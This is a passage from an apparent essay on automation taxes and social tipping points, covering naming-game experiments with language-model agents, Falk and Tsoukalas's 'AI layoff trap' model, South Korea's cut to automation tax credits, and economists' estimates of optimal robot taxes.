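| Model | To overturn the stronger letter | To overturn the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 67% (16 of 24) | 46% (11 of 24) |
| Llama 3 70B | 13% (6 of 48) | 2% (1 of 48) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% (10 of 24) | none needed |
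| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% (5 of 24) | 21% (5 of 24) |

The differences would have been hard to predict from a single copy. With no earlier rounds to go on, Llama 3.1 chose the two letters almost equally often, but all 40 of its groups settled on the same one. Its copies responded differently to the same pattern of matches and mismatches depending on the letter, and repeated play magnified this bias.

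In *Indirect tipping*, a follow-up with other models, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used words for emotions instead of letters. They calculated that in large groups of one DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3 percent could replace one word with another, while reversing the change would take more than 63 percent. For another pair of words, the group switched one way by itself and no committed group could switch it back. The committed share needed to change the word also rose or fell with group size, and settled only in large groups.

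These results are about AI systems, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* warns that language models are inconsistent and biased stand-ins for people. The four models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. Still, critical values in the same simple game ranged from zero to 67 percent, which is a good reason not to apply Centola's 25 percent to a workplace or a parliament.

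### The dispute over social tipping points

Some researchers doubt that social tipping points are a useful idea outside the laboratory. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems*, found 23 distinct features in scientists' definitions of the term. Manjana Milkoreit, a social scientist, later told the journalist Sanne Bloemink (*Social tipping points*, 2025) that there was very little evidence for social tipping points and no clear example of one in which a norm had changed. Milkoreit also argued that institutions dampen change and so may make societies harder to tip than natural systems.

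Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that researchers now apply the term "tipping point" to things as different as ocean currents, social cohesion and food waste. Researchers first used it for American neighbourhoods that supposedly changed from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white population passed a certain share, but later evidence has called that model into question. Kopp and colleagues add that social changes which look abrupt often have causes going back decades, so crediting the final trigger can be misleading.

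Timothy Lenton replied in Bloemink's article that tipping points involve technology and economics as well as norms. His example was Danish wind power. In the late 1970s the government began paying 30 percent of the cost of building turbines, and the industry later grew until its power was very cheap. Milkoreit was unconvinced by such examples. She questioned whether Norway's electric cars were a fundamental change, since Norwegians still have cars and roads. The economist Rick van der Ploeg complained in the same article that research on social tipping is mostly about past changes and predicts little.

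Milkoreit and Lenton have since come to agree on some points. Both co-wrote *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), which reserves the term "tipping point" for changes with self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. The feedback must be strong enough that each unit of change causes at least one more, as each switch did among the ten managers. By this definition the spread of smartphones was not a tipping point, because it had feedback and lock-in but no sharp threshold. Abrams and colleagues also accept that a threshold is rarely one fixed number. For example, the price at which drivers switch to electric cars depends on petrol prices and the number of charging stations.

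This narrower definition answers much of the criticism, but it also exposes a gap in the experiments, which provide good evidence of feedback and thresholds but much less of persistence. In Centola's groups the confederates were still playing, and Andreoni's students had all come to prefer green. To test for hysteresis, researchers would have to remove the confederates or restore the old rewards after a group had switched. The threshold model predicts that the new convention would persist.

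### Norms of human involvement

None of these experiments tested a norm that people should do certain work or make certain decisions. Such a norm would have a critical value of this kind only if organisations kept people involved partly because other organisations do. For example, a hospital might have a doctor read every scan because patients and courts expect it, and they might expect it because most hospitals do it. If most hospitals stopped, a court might start asking why the others still relied on doctors, who get tired. But where firms only compare wages with the price of AI, any critical value comes from relative costs, as with coal and gas, rather than from a convention.

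Organisations would also have to see what others were doing and be free to copy them. Both conditions are more likely to hold in customer service than in government. If the law requires a human judge, a court cannot switch to AI just because courts abroad have done so. The norm's critical value might also differ between professions and countries, in which case no single tax rate would suit them all.

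A tax on automation would lower b, the reward for dropping the norm. In Andreoni's experiment, all six groups switched when b was 40 percent of p. When b was 14 percent of p, none of the baseline groups switched, although some groups did when the researchers also made another change, such as holding a poll. A tax that lowered b from 40 to 35 percent of p would have raised q* only from 30 to 32.5 percent, still below 35, so the model predicts the groups would have switched anyway. The reward for using AI would also grow as AI became cheaper and more capable, so a tax rate high enough one year might be too low the next.

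Customers who always insist on dealing with a person are also a committed minority, and enough of them could bring human service back. But restoring a norm may be much harder than ending it, as it was for some of the word pairs in Flint's study. A company that has dismissed its staff and lost their skills cannot easily return to human work. In that respect it acts rather like a confederate who never changes names.

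Attempts to protect the norm could also backfire. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a model in which the same intervention can tip a norm, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on what people care about and how burdensome they find the new behaviour. Van der Ploeg worries that a push for change may split a society into hostile groups. A committed minority may also be insincere. Centola and colleagues note that the Chinese government has rewarded people for posting anonymously on social media to steer discussion away from grievances. A government or company that wanted to end a norm of human involvement could use AI agents to steer discussion in the same way, probably at much lower cost.

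## A model of an automation tax, and the tasks it would leave automated

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, mathematically models firms that choose between workers and AI on profit alone. A firm that replaces workers keeps the whole saving, but those workers then spend less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales. Firms therefore automate more than is good even for their own profits. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on each automated task can correct this, while a basic income or a tax on profits cannot.

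In the model, a high tax is justified when AI is moderately cheaper than people. When AI is far cheaper, the same tax returns no work to people, and automating everything is efficient by the model's own standard.

### The firm's choice and the joint optimum

The values below come from one of the paper's illustrations and do not describe a real industry. Amounts of money are per task and measured in units of a worker's pay.

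| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of firms in the sector | 7 |
| L | number of tasks each firm has to do | cancels out |
| α | share of its tasks that a firm automates | the firm chooses |
| w | a worker's pay for one task | 1 |
| c | cost of having AI do the task | 0.30 |
| s | saving from automating it, w − c | 0.70 |
| k | friction, or how quickly tasks get harder to hand over | 1 |
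| λ | share of income that workers spend in the sector | 0.5 |
| η | share of lost pay that displaced workers recover | 0.30 |
| ℓ | spending the sector loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.35 |
| A | spending in the sector from other sources | 10 |

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Fitting AI into the task at position α in this order adds a cost of kα. With k = 1, the added cost rises from 0 for the first task to 0.50 for the task halfway through and 1 for the last.

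Automation also reduces spending. A displaced worker loses pay of 1 and recovers 0.30 through a new job or financial support. Half of the missing 0.70 would have gone to this sector, so its sales fall by 0.35. If ᾱ is the average share of tasks that firms automate, total sales are

D = A + λwLN − ℓLNᾱ

The firms divide these sales equally. Each automated task costs every firm ℓ/N, or 0.05 with seven firms, including the firm that automated it. That firm's gain from automating one more task is the saving, minus the friction, minus its own lost sales:

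s − kα − ℓ/N

It keeps automating until this reaches zero, at

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k = (0.70 − 0.05) / 1 = 65 percent

If the seven firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would subtract the whole of ℓ, because a sale that one firm loses through another's layoffs is still a loss to the group. They would stop at

α = (s − ℓ) / k = (0.70 − 0.35) / 1 = 35 percent

Automating the task halfway down the queue saves a firm 0.70 and costs it 0.50 in friction and 0.05 in its own lost sales. The firm gains 0.15, but its six rivals lose 0.30 between them. As Tsoukalas put it in HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*, the lost demand "gets spread thin across the entire economy".

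The more firms there are, the less of this loss each one bears. The next table varies N and keeps the other values the same.

| Firms | Own lost sales per automated task | Share automated | Average profit gain per task | Correcting tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 35% | 0.061 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.175 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 65% | 0.016 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.0035 | 69.7% | 0.001 | 0.347 |
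| very many | almost 0 | 70% | 0 | 0.35 |

The profit gain is measured against a sector with no automation and averaged over all tasks. With very many firms, the gain disappears because lost sales and friction use up the whole saving. Workers' income, including what they recover after losing a job, falls to 51 percent of its original level, compared with 75.5 percent at the joint optimum.

Even a firm that understands the problem does best to automate 65 percent, whatever its rivals do, because the formula for its best choice does not depend on how much they automate. If it held back, it would give up its own savings and still lose sales because of the other firms' layoffs. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, the writer John Ganz (2026) compares the model to Marx's argument that competition forces each firm into choices that make sense for it but harm firms as a whole.

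In one version of the model, firms switch abruptly from automating nothing to automating everything. Suppose there is no friction, a task costs 1 in wages or 0.60 with AI, and workers spend all their pay in the sector and recover none of it after a layoff. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.40 but removes 1 of spending, a loss all the firms share equally. With two firms, each would lose 0.50 in sales for every task it automated, so neither automates anything. With three, each loses 0.33, so all three automate everything, and each ends up 0.60 per task worse off than if none had. A tax of 0.07 per task would take them back to no automation. Like the carbon price that reversed the order of British power stations, the tax only has to close a narrow gap, in this case between the 0.33 loss and the 0.40 saving. If friction varies from task to task, the change is gradual.

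### Which policies change the firm's decision

Falk and Tsoukalas compare the tax with other remedies by asking whether each changes the gain from automating one more task. The table below applies their formulas to the seven firms. The sizes of the retraining, profit-sharing and agreement policies are illustrative.

| Policy | Share automated | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income of any size | 65% | 35% |
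| Profit tax at any rate below 100% | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.30 to 0.60 | 67% | 50% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Six firms agree to maximise their joint profit | 44% on average | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income adds to A, the spending from other sources. Everyone receives the same amount with or without a job, so the payment raises a firm's sales equally whether or not the firm lays anyone off. It can keep people out of poverty and support profits, but it does not change s, k, ℓ or N. Falk and Tsoukalas note that higher profits could also attract new firms, which would widen the gap between the firms' choice and the joint optimum.

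A profit tax fails to reduce automation for another reason. A firm that pays 20 percent of its profit in tax keeps 80 percent, so the amount of automation that maximises its profit before tax also maximises its profit after tax. Such a tax could raise a lot of money from automation without discouraging any. Falk and Tsoukalas complain that public debate often confuses a profit tax with a robot tax, which charges for each machine or task.

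Retraining does affect the firm's decision, because it helps displaced workers recover more of their pay and so lowers ℓ. In this example it increases automation slightly, from 65 to 67 percent, since firms lose fewer customers when they lay people off. The gap still narrows, because automation does less harm and the joint optimum rises from 35 to 50 percent. If workers recovered all their lost pay, the gap would close, with both figures at 70 percent. That would be good for workers' incomes, but people would still have influence through their work only if their new jobs provided it.

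Profit-sharing has little effect because workers spend only part of their share in the sector, and most of that goes to rival firms. An agreement among six of the seven firms does better, since each member would automate 40 percent of tasks. The seventh firm would automate 65 percent and benefit from the others' restraint, so each member would have reason to leave. Members would also find it hard to check how much the others were automating.

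### The correcting tax

The simplest remedy is to charge each firm for the sales it takes from its rivals. A tax of τ per automated task lowers the firm's choice to (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k. This equals the joint optimum when

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Economists call a charge like this, equal to the harm a decision does to others, a *Pigouvian tax*. The tax is 0.30 with seven firms, the same as the cost of the AI, and 0.35 with very many firms, or 117 percent of that cost.

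A 3 percent levy does far less. On an AI cost of 0.30, it adds 0.009 per task and reduces automation from 70 percent to 69.1 percent. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the joint optimum, so the first steps towards the optimum are the most valuable. The levy removes about 5 percent of the loss, and a tax at half the correct rate removes three quarters. This is why Falk and Tsoukalas think even an imprecise tax would be worthwhile.

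The formula for the tax does not include the AI's cost, so the correcting tax stays at 0.35 per task if AI becomes cheaper. A levy set as a percentage of spending on AI would shrink with that spending.

To collect the tax, officials would have to know how many tasks a firm has automated. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, which a tax authority can demand but a rival firm cannot. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an AI system has no obvious equivalent of a wage to tax, and considers taxing companies' use of AI instead. If the tax covered only outside models used over the internet, some companies might develop their own to avoid it, though doing so would be too expensive for most companies that use AI merely as a tool.

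If the government spent the tax revenue on retraining or wage insurance, displaced workers would recover more of their pay. That would lower ℓ, and with it the correcting tax, so Falk and Tsoukalas expect that a successful tax might be temporary.

### A $28 worker and a $2 robot

The results above depend on AI costing 30 percent as much as a person. Angelo (2026), in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*, reports a more extreme example from Zak Kidd, founder of the AI company AskHumans, in which a hotel replaces a housekeeper who costs $28 an hour with a robot that costs $2. Kidd wants states to charge businesses for each task that a humanoid robot takes over from a person, to replace the lost taxes from the worker's job. With a slight tax, the robot would still cost less than the housekeeper.

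The robot costs about 0.07 of the worker's pay, so automating a task now saves about 0.93 of that pay. In this example, there are very many firms, ℓ is still 0.35, and the friction k is halved to 0.5 on the assumption that firms have become better at handing work over. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The formula for the firm's choice gives 0.93/0.5, or 186 percent. A firm cannot automate more than all its tasks, so it automates 100 percent.

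| Tax per automated task | Share automated, AI costs 0.30 and k = 1 | Share automated, AI costs 0.07 and k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.35 | 35% | 100% |
| 0.43 | 27% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 86% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 46% |
| 0.93 | 0% | 0% |

With the cheaper AI, no task returns to people until the tax passes 0.43. Automating the task that is hardest to automate saves the firm 0.93 and costs it 0.50 in friction, so the firm still gains 0.43. In the hotel, that threshold would be a tax of about $12 an hour on a robot that costs $2 an hour. The correcting tax of 0.35, or $9.80 an hour, is below the threshold, so it would raise money without returning any of the cleaning to people.

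The joint optimum is now also full automation, since (0.93 − 0.35)/0.5 is more than 1. The firms still impose losses on one another, but on every task these losses are smaller than the saving. A government using the model to set an efficient tax would therefore have no reason to bring any of the work back.

The tax affects *marginal tasks*, where a firm is nearly indifferent between using a person and a machine. A tax of 0.10 returns a task to a person only if AI's advantage on it, after friction, is less than 0.10. A tenth of all tasks fall into that range when AI costs 0.30, and none do when it costs 0.07.

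Existing taxes probably affect the same kind of task. According to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective US tax is 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment. The article summarises work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that this difference has led companies to automate even where machines have little or no advantage. As a simplification, suppose both taxes are surcharges on cost. A worker who costs $20 before tax costs $25.10 after it, and a $23 machine costs $24.15. The company buys the machine, even though it costs more than the worker before tax. Equal tax rates would return that task to the worker but would make no difference to the housekeeper.

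A tax on very cheap AI could also give the government a reason to keep the work automated. In the example, revenue is highest at a tax of about 0.47 per task, when firms still automate 93 percent of tasks. Above that level, the government loses more revenue from tasks that return to people than it gains from the higher rate. Kidd's proposal to replace lost revenue depends on the robots continuing to work.

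The model's optimum can include human work if the planner counts workers' income as well as profits. Falk and Tsoukalas left workers' income out of their main comparison to make the case for intervention as weak as possible, but they also give a formula for a planner who values both. With the cheap AI, this planner would keep some human work if workers' income had more than about a tenth of the total weight. At a weight of 30 percent, the best share to automate is 56 percent, and the tax needed to reach it is 0.65, or about $18 an hour on the $2 robot.

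However, that planner values human work only for the pay it provides. If cash support fully replaced lost wages, the planner would return to full automation. The model doesn't represent the loss of influence that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. Designing a tax to preserve people's influence would require another way to decide how much human work is enough.

### How long a levy delays automation

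The model covers a single period, so it cannot show what happens as AI gets cheaper, but a simple calculation can give an idea. Suppose the cost of having AI do a task halves every year, a worker's pay stays the same, and there is no friction. A tax of t on the cost of AI multiplies that cost by 1 + t, which delays the break-even date, when AI becomes as cheap as the worker, by log₂(1 + t) years.

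| Levy on AI's cost | Delay to the break-even date |
|---|---|
| 3% | 16 days |
| 10% | 50 days |
| 50% | 7 months |
| 100% | 1 year |
| 1,300% | 3.8 years |

The last row is the levy that would make the $2 robot cost as much as the $28 housekeeper. If costs halved every five years, as they might for machines with expensive moving parts, each delay would be five times as long, and a 10 percent levy would delay automation by about eight months. Firms could take longer to automate than the break-even date implies because they have contracts to honour and staff to retrain, but this would be true without a levy too.

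A fixed percentage levy slows automation but does not stop it. To keep the task at break-even, a legislature would have to double the ratio of the taxed price to the untaxed price every year, which means a levy of 100 percent after one year, 300 percent after two and 700 percent after three.

A fixed charge per task works differently because it does not shrink as AI gets cheaper. A charge of 0.35 of the worker's pay delays the break-even date by about seven and a half months, and a charge of 0.90 delays it by a little over three years. If the charge equals the worker's full pay, AI never becomes cheaper than the worker, so this tax does have a critical value, though it is far above most tax rates. The correcting tax in the basic model can approach the worker's pay but never reach it, because the spending lost in a layoff cannot exceed the worker's lost pay.

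### Doubts about the assumptions

Falk and Tsoukalas describe their model as deliberately simple, with one sector, one period and identical firms. They consider these choices conservative. In a real economy, layoffs in one sector would reduce spending in others, which might then lay off workers too. The basic model leaves out this reinforcing loop. They add that firms cannot easily undo large investments in AI, which they see as a reason to act early.

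Other simplifications make the problem look larger. *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, a review of the model, objects that it closes the sector off from the rest of the economy, treats the abilities and costs of AI as known, and assumes that business owners spend nothing in the sector. Falk and Tsoukalas relax the last assumption. Without friction, owners would have to spend at least ℓ/s of their profits in the sector to keep automation from reducing demand. Falk and Tsoukalas think owners are unlikely to spend that much. But cheaper AI makes the condition easier to meet, because ℓ/s falls from 50 percent when AI costs 0.30 to 38 percent when it costs 0.07.

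The model's treatment of prices is another weak point. Firms in the model sell everything they produce, so when spending falls, prices fall and no goods go unsold. If hotels take in less money for the same rooms, their owners and workers lose income, but their guests gain by paying less. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain when AI also increases output. In their model, more productive AI makes over-automation worse because firms also automate to take customers from one another, so the correcting tax must be higher than ℓ(1 − 1/N).

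Wages could also adjust. If layoffs pushed pay down from 1 to 0.80, firms facing an AI cost of 0.30 would automate 50 percent of tasks instead of 70. This adjustment protects jobs by lowering their pay. Falk and Tsoukalas find that it cannot close the gap until pay falls almost to the cost of the AI, which would be $2 an hour for the housekeeper.

The most important assumption is how much income displaced workers recover. The basic model holds η fixed and creates no new kinds of work. If workers soon found better-paid jobs, η would rise above 1 and each layoff would increase spending. Firms would then automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that earlier technologies often led eventually to better jobs, but cite evidence that the displaced workers themselves suffered large and lasting losses.

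Evidence about AI itself is still mixed. Fortune (2026) describes the venture capital firm a16z's case against predictions of mass job losses. Stanford researchers found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but a16z points out that the researchers also found more entry-level jobs where AI assists people instead of replacing them. The economist Anton Korinek replies that AI able to do everything people can would not be another Industrial Revolution. History would then be a poor guide to η, because AI could do the new jobs too.

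Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a weakness in the economy that would become serious if layoffs outpaced rehiring, and they do not claim that this is already happening. To detect it, they suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so this pattern would be hard to explain without something like their model. Because a tax in one country might push automation abroad, they also suggest international coordination or charges at the border.

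### The dispute over basic income

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, disputes the paper's verdict on it. In an article for the newsletter Forward Future, he argues that Falk and Tsoukalas found no effect on behaviour because they had defined a basic income as something that could not have one. He thinks it would raise η, because people with a secure income could afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job. They might also pay more for live music or handmade goods, which the model cannot represent because it treats human and machine work as identical.

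Santens is right about the definition. Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that their result should not be read as a verdict on every kind of basic income, and they call basic income a complement to the tax. They have also softened the abstract, which first claimed that "only" a Pigouvian tax could solve the problem. The version Ganz quoted in August 2026 omits "only."

But Santens's argument does not show that a basic income would keep people in work. In the model, a higher η narrows the gap by making automation less harmful, but with very many firms the share of tasks they automate stays at 70 percent. If a secure income also let workers hold out for 10 percent more pay, the saving from replacing them would rise from 0.70 to 0.80, and firms would automate 80 percent of tasks. A preference for human work could reduce automation, but Santens does not estimate how strong that preference might be.

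Santens would not mind the extra automation, because he wants robots to advance as fast as they safely can. He blames the harm on a rule that makes people's income depend on a job, and would tax automation to pay for a basic income, not to slow automation down. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, Santens (2026) later proposed using the tax as a threat. Companies could avoid it by sharing their gains from AI through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices, or payments to the workers they displace. The four-day week would keep people in their jobs longer than the other two options, because a company could choose either of those, automate all its work and still avoid the tax.

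## South Korea's cut in automation tax credits, and how high economists would set a robot tax

In August 2017 the South Korean government said it would give larger companies less tax relief on automation equipment. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, reported the plan as a first move that might slow automation, and newspapers abroad also called it a robot tax. Korea had only reduced a subsidy, but that raises what a company pays for a robot, as a tax would, so the change is one of the few real trials of anything like an automation tax.

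### A two-point cut

Since 2002, South Korean companies had been able to subtract part of the cost of new automated equipment from their corporate tax bills. A cut to this tax credit took effect at the start of 2018, and *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) gives the rates before and after it.

| Company size | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 | Cost of a $100,000 machine after the credit |
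|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% | $93,000, unchanged |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | $95,000, then $97,000 |
| Large | 3% | 1% | $97,000, then $99,000 |

To count as small, a company needed sales below roughly $70 million to $145 million, depending on its industry, and could not belong to a large business group.

The average Korean-made robot cost about $22,000 in those years, so the cut added $440 to the cost of buying one. It added $8,000 for the most expensive robots, which cost around $400,000. Companies can also deduct a machine's cost from their taxable profit as the machine ages. With those deductions included, Braun's worked example implies that a $100,000 machine's cost to a medium-sized company rose from about $75,500 to $77,500, or 2.6 percent.

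The government that took office in May 2017 withdrew several tax breaks from large companies to reduce inequality and help smaller ones compete, not to slow automation. But in 2023 Korea temporarily raised its investment credits, to basic rates of between 3 and 25 percent, according to PwC's tax guide *Korea, Republic of*. *Don't tax the robot* (2025), a Korea Times opinion piece that opposes taxing machines, reports that people in Korea and elsewhere are now proposing token taxes as well as robot taxes.

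### Robot purchases after the cut

Braun and four co-authors compared robot installations in the same industries in Korea and Japan, which have similar incomes per head and both use many robots. After the cut, annual installations in Korea fell by about 30 percent relative to Japan. A second statistical method also showed a fall, but chance could explain it. Within Korea, installations fell most in the industries with the largest share of affected companies.

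A 30 percent fall is a very large response to a 2.6 percent rise in cost. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) summarises earlier research, which typically finds that investment falls by 0.5 to 1 percent when the share of the return that a company keeps after tax falls by 1 percent. One prominent study found a fall of about 1.5 percent. If the Korean cut was equivalent to a 2.6 percent fall in that share, these estimates imply that companies would have bought only 1 to 4 percent fewer robots.

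Other research makes the Korean result look less extreme. Braun cites a study in which investment fell by 17 to 20 percent after a government ended a rule that let companies deduct 40 percent of a machine's cost early. On her assumptions, such a rule is worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 machine, slightly less than the $2,000 that Korean companies lost, so a fall of about a fifth in Korea would not have been surprising.

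The rest of the fall may have had other causes. In 2018 Korea also raised the corporate tax rate for its most profitable companies, and the industry figures include the robots those companies installed. Korean installations had already started to fall in 2017, before the cut took effect. A company expecting a smaller credit in 2018 had a reason to buy early, so the cut alone should have raised purchases in 2017.

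Braun then used company accounts, excluding the most profitable companies. The accounts do not list robots separately, so she measured all investment in fixed assets. Compared with similar companies that kept the 7 percent credit, affected companies cut this investment by about 3 percent of their total assets a year, about half of what the average company in her sample invested. Tax records show that only about a quarter of large companies claimed the credit. If the whole effect came from a quarter of the affected companies, those companies must have cut investment by around 11 percent of their assets, nearly twice the average company's total investment. This is possible, because companies that claim such credits tend to invest heavily. But the comparison probably also picked up other policies that favoured small companies over large ones.

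Even a true fall of 30 percent in purchases would not mean fewer robots at work, because the total keeps growing as long as companies buy more robots than they scrap. A country that buys 200 robots a year and scraps 80 gains 120 a year. If purchases fall by 30 percent to 140, it still gains 60, half as many as before. In 2021 Korean factories had 1,000 robots for every 10,000 workers, more than any other country and two and a half times as many as Japan. At most, the cut seems to have slowed automation.

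### Jobs after the cut

Braun found no clear change in employment across the affected companies as a whole. Larger and older companies, which usually find it easier to raise money, employed about 4 percent more people than similar unaffected companies. Their wage bills hardly rose, so the extra workers were probably low-paid. Smaller and younger companies invested less and did not hire more. She also reports the results of *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax*, a study of the same reform by Dongik Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach. They found that employment rose by about 3.8 percent at companies with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell.

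Operating profits at the larger and older companies rose by nearly a fifth relative to similar unaffected companies. Braun concludes that the old credit had encouraged these companies to buy robots that added little to production. This may be partly right, but a credit worth 3 to 5 percent of a machine's price should not lead a well-run company to give up so much profit. The size of the increase is another sign that the comparison reflects other factors besides the credit cut.

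Evidence from Japan suggests the opposite effect on jobs. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that a Japanese tax credit led companies to adopt more robots, and that companies employed more people one to three years after adopting them. Companies often buy robots because they are expanding, and those that buy robots may take business from rivals that don't, so total employment may not have risen. Still, a government cannot assume that whenever its tax stops a company from buying a robot, it saves a job at that company.

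### Correcting the American tax code

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated which tax rates would remove the bias described earlier in the US tax system towards machines. The bias has grown because the effective tax on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the tax reform of 2017. More generous depreciation rules caused about half of this decline.

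The economic case for an automation tax depends on tasks that a machine and a worker can do at about the same cost. Suppose each would cost a company $25 an hour. After a 25.5 percent tax on wages, the worker takes home about $18.60. Replacing the worker saves the company nothing, but the government loses $6.40 an hour in tax. If the worker would have accepted take-home pay of $15, they also lose $3.60 an hour above what they needed to take the job. A tax that prevents this replacement costs the economy almost nothing and preserves $10 an hour, minus any tax the machine would have brought in. A higher tax also blocks replacements that would have saved companies real money, and at some rate the losses match the gains.

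Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best automation tax would be 10.15 percent if other taxes stayed as they were in the 2010s. A company would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent, and employment would rise by 1.14 percent, or about 1.8 million jobs in an economy with 160 million. If the government could also lower the tax on capital from 10 to 8.39 percent, the best automation tax would be 12.9 percent and employment would rise by 1.59 percent. The lower capital tax would improve the machines used in tasks already automated, while the automation tax would keep machines from spreading to tasks where they save little.

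Fully correcting the taxes on labour and capital would remove the need for an automation tax. Acemoglu and colleagues would tax labour at 18.22 percent and capital at 26.65 percent. The supplies of labour and capital respond about equally to tax, which on its own would justify similar rates. But wage bargaining and other features of the labour market already keep employment too low, so labour gets the lower rate. These rates would raise employment by 4.02 percent and welfare by the equivalent of 0.38 percent of consumption.

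The full correction would create the most employment, but it would raise labour's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points, compared with 1.93 points for the 10.15 percent automation tax. In American private business outside farming, labour's share fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017, so the automation tax would reverse a little over a quarter of the decline. If people's influence depends more on their share of income than on how many of them have jobs, the automation tax might protect it better, even though economists consider that reform second-best.

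The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this reasoning ignores what displaced workers do next. A cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine, for example, can do other useful work. The criticism is only partly fair, because workers in the model do move to the remaining tasks. But the main version of the model leaves out new kinds of work, and including them would weaken the case for the tax.

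### Taxing robots to reduce inequality

Two other studies assume that the purpose of a robot tax is to redistribute income. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which robots compete with routine workers. People already in routine jobs cannot move to other occupations, while young people choose their skills before they start work. A robot tax supports the existing routine workers' wages, so it is worth some loss of output until they have all retired. After that, the best rate is zero. If some of these workers are 30 today, a tax could be justified for some 35 years, though fewer and fewer people would benefit from it.

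The tax also stops being useful if robots take over all the routine work, because there are then no routine wages left for it to support. Rebelo, Guerreiro and Teles found in another version of the model that taxing robots is worthwhile as long as automation is partial, provided the government also gives everyone a lump sum.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derived a formula for the best robot tax from the effect of robots on pay at different income levels. Using estimates for the United States, they calculated a tax of between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, about the size of the Korean cut.

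| Study | Goal | Key assumption | Rate | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, automation tax only | Correct the bias towards machines | Other taxes stay as in the 2010s | 10.15% | Employment up 1.14% |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, full correction | Correct the bias towards machines | Government can reset taxes on labour and capital | No automation tax | Employment up 4.02% |
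| Guerreiro and colleagues | Reduce inequality | Older routine workers cannot change occupation | Above zero, then zero once they retire | Less inequality while they are working |
| Costinot and Werning | Reduce inequality | Measured wage effects show what a tax would undo | 1% to 3.7% | Slightly smaller gaps in pay |

None of these studies used evidence on today's AI. Falk and Tsoukalas's model covers AI but uses illustrative inputs. Costinot and Werning's method could produce a tax rate for AI once economists know how AI affects wages at different income levels.

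### Why the best rate can fall as machines improve

Costinot and Werning found that the best robot tax rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. The rate depends on the harm done by one more dollar of robots, which can shrink while the total harm increases.

For example, suppose that every 1 percent increase in the number of robots widens the pay gap by the same amount. A country with 1,000 robots costing $100,000 each would spend $1 million on 1 percent more. Later it has 10,000 robots costing $50,000 each, so 1 percent more costs $5 million but widens the gap by the same amount. Each extra dollar spent on robots now does 80 percent less harm, so a tax that matches the harm falls too, even though the pay gap is much wider. If prices fell so fast that total spending on robots shrank, the harm per dollar and the best tax would rise.

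In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the rate falls for a different reason: the workers it protects retire. This assumes young people can still train for work that machines do not do. If AI also took over non-routine jobs, each new generation would include people who could not escape competition from machines, and the retirement of older workers would no longer be a reason to end the tax.

### Why influence is missing from these calculations

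In these studies, economists judge a policy by how much people can consume and how much they have to work for it, and the studies of inequality give extra weight to people with less. By this measure, a cash transfer that fully replaces a lost wage leaves a person better off, because they have the same income and more free time. The measure does not count the loss of influence. Economists can estimate wages and employment from surveys and tax records, but they have no comparable data on how much people value being needed.

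The omission matters most when machines have replaced people completely. Guerreiro and colleagues would then set the robot tax at zero. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people would by then have lost the influence that came from doing the work. A tax meant to preserve that influence would have to start while people were still doing the work, and it might have to rise as machines improved.

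## Social Security indexing and other policy numbers that adjust automatically

A tax that has to rise as machines improve needs either a legislature willing to keep raising it or a rule that raises it automatically. Governments have used automatic rules for pensions and minimum wages for decades. Some have long worked well, but one that the US Congress passed in 1972 contained an error that helped push Social Security towards insolvency.

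### Fixed, indexed and self-correcting numbers

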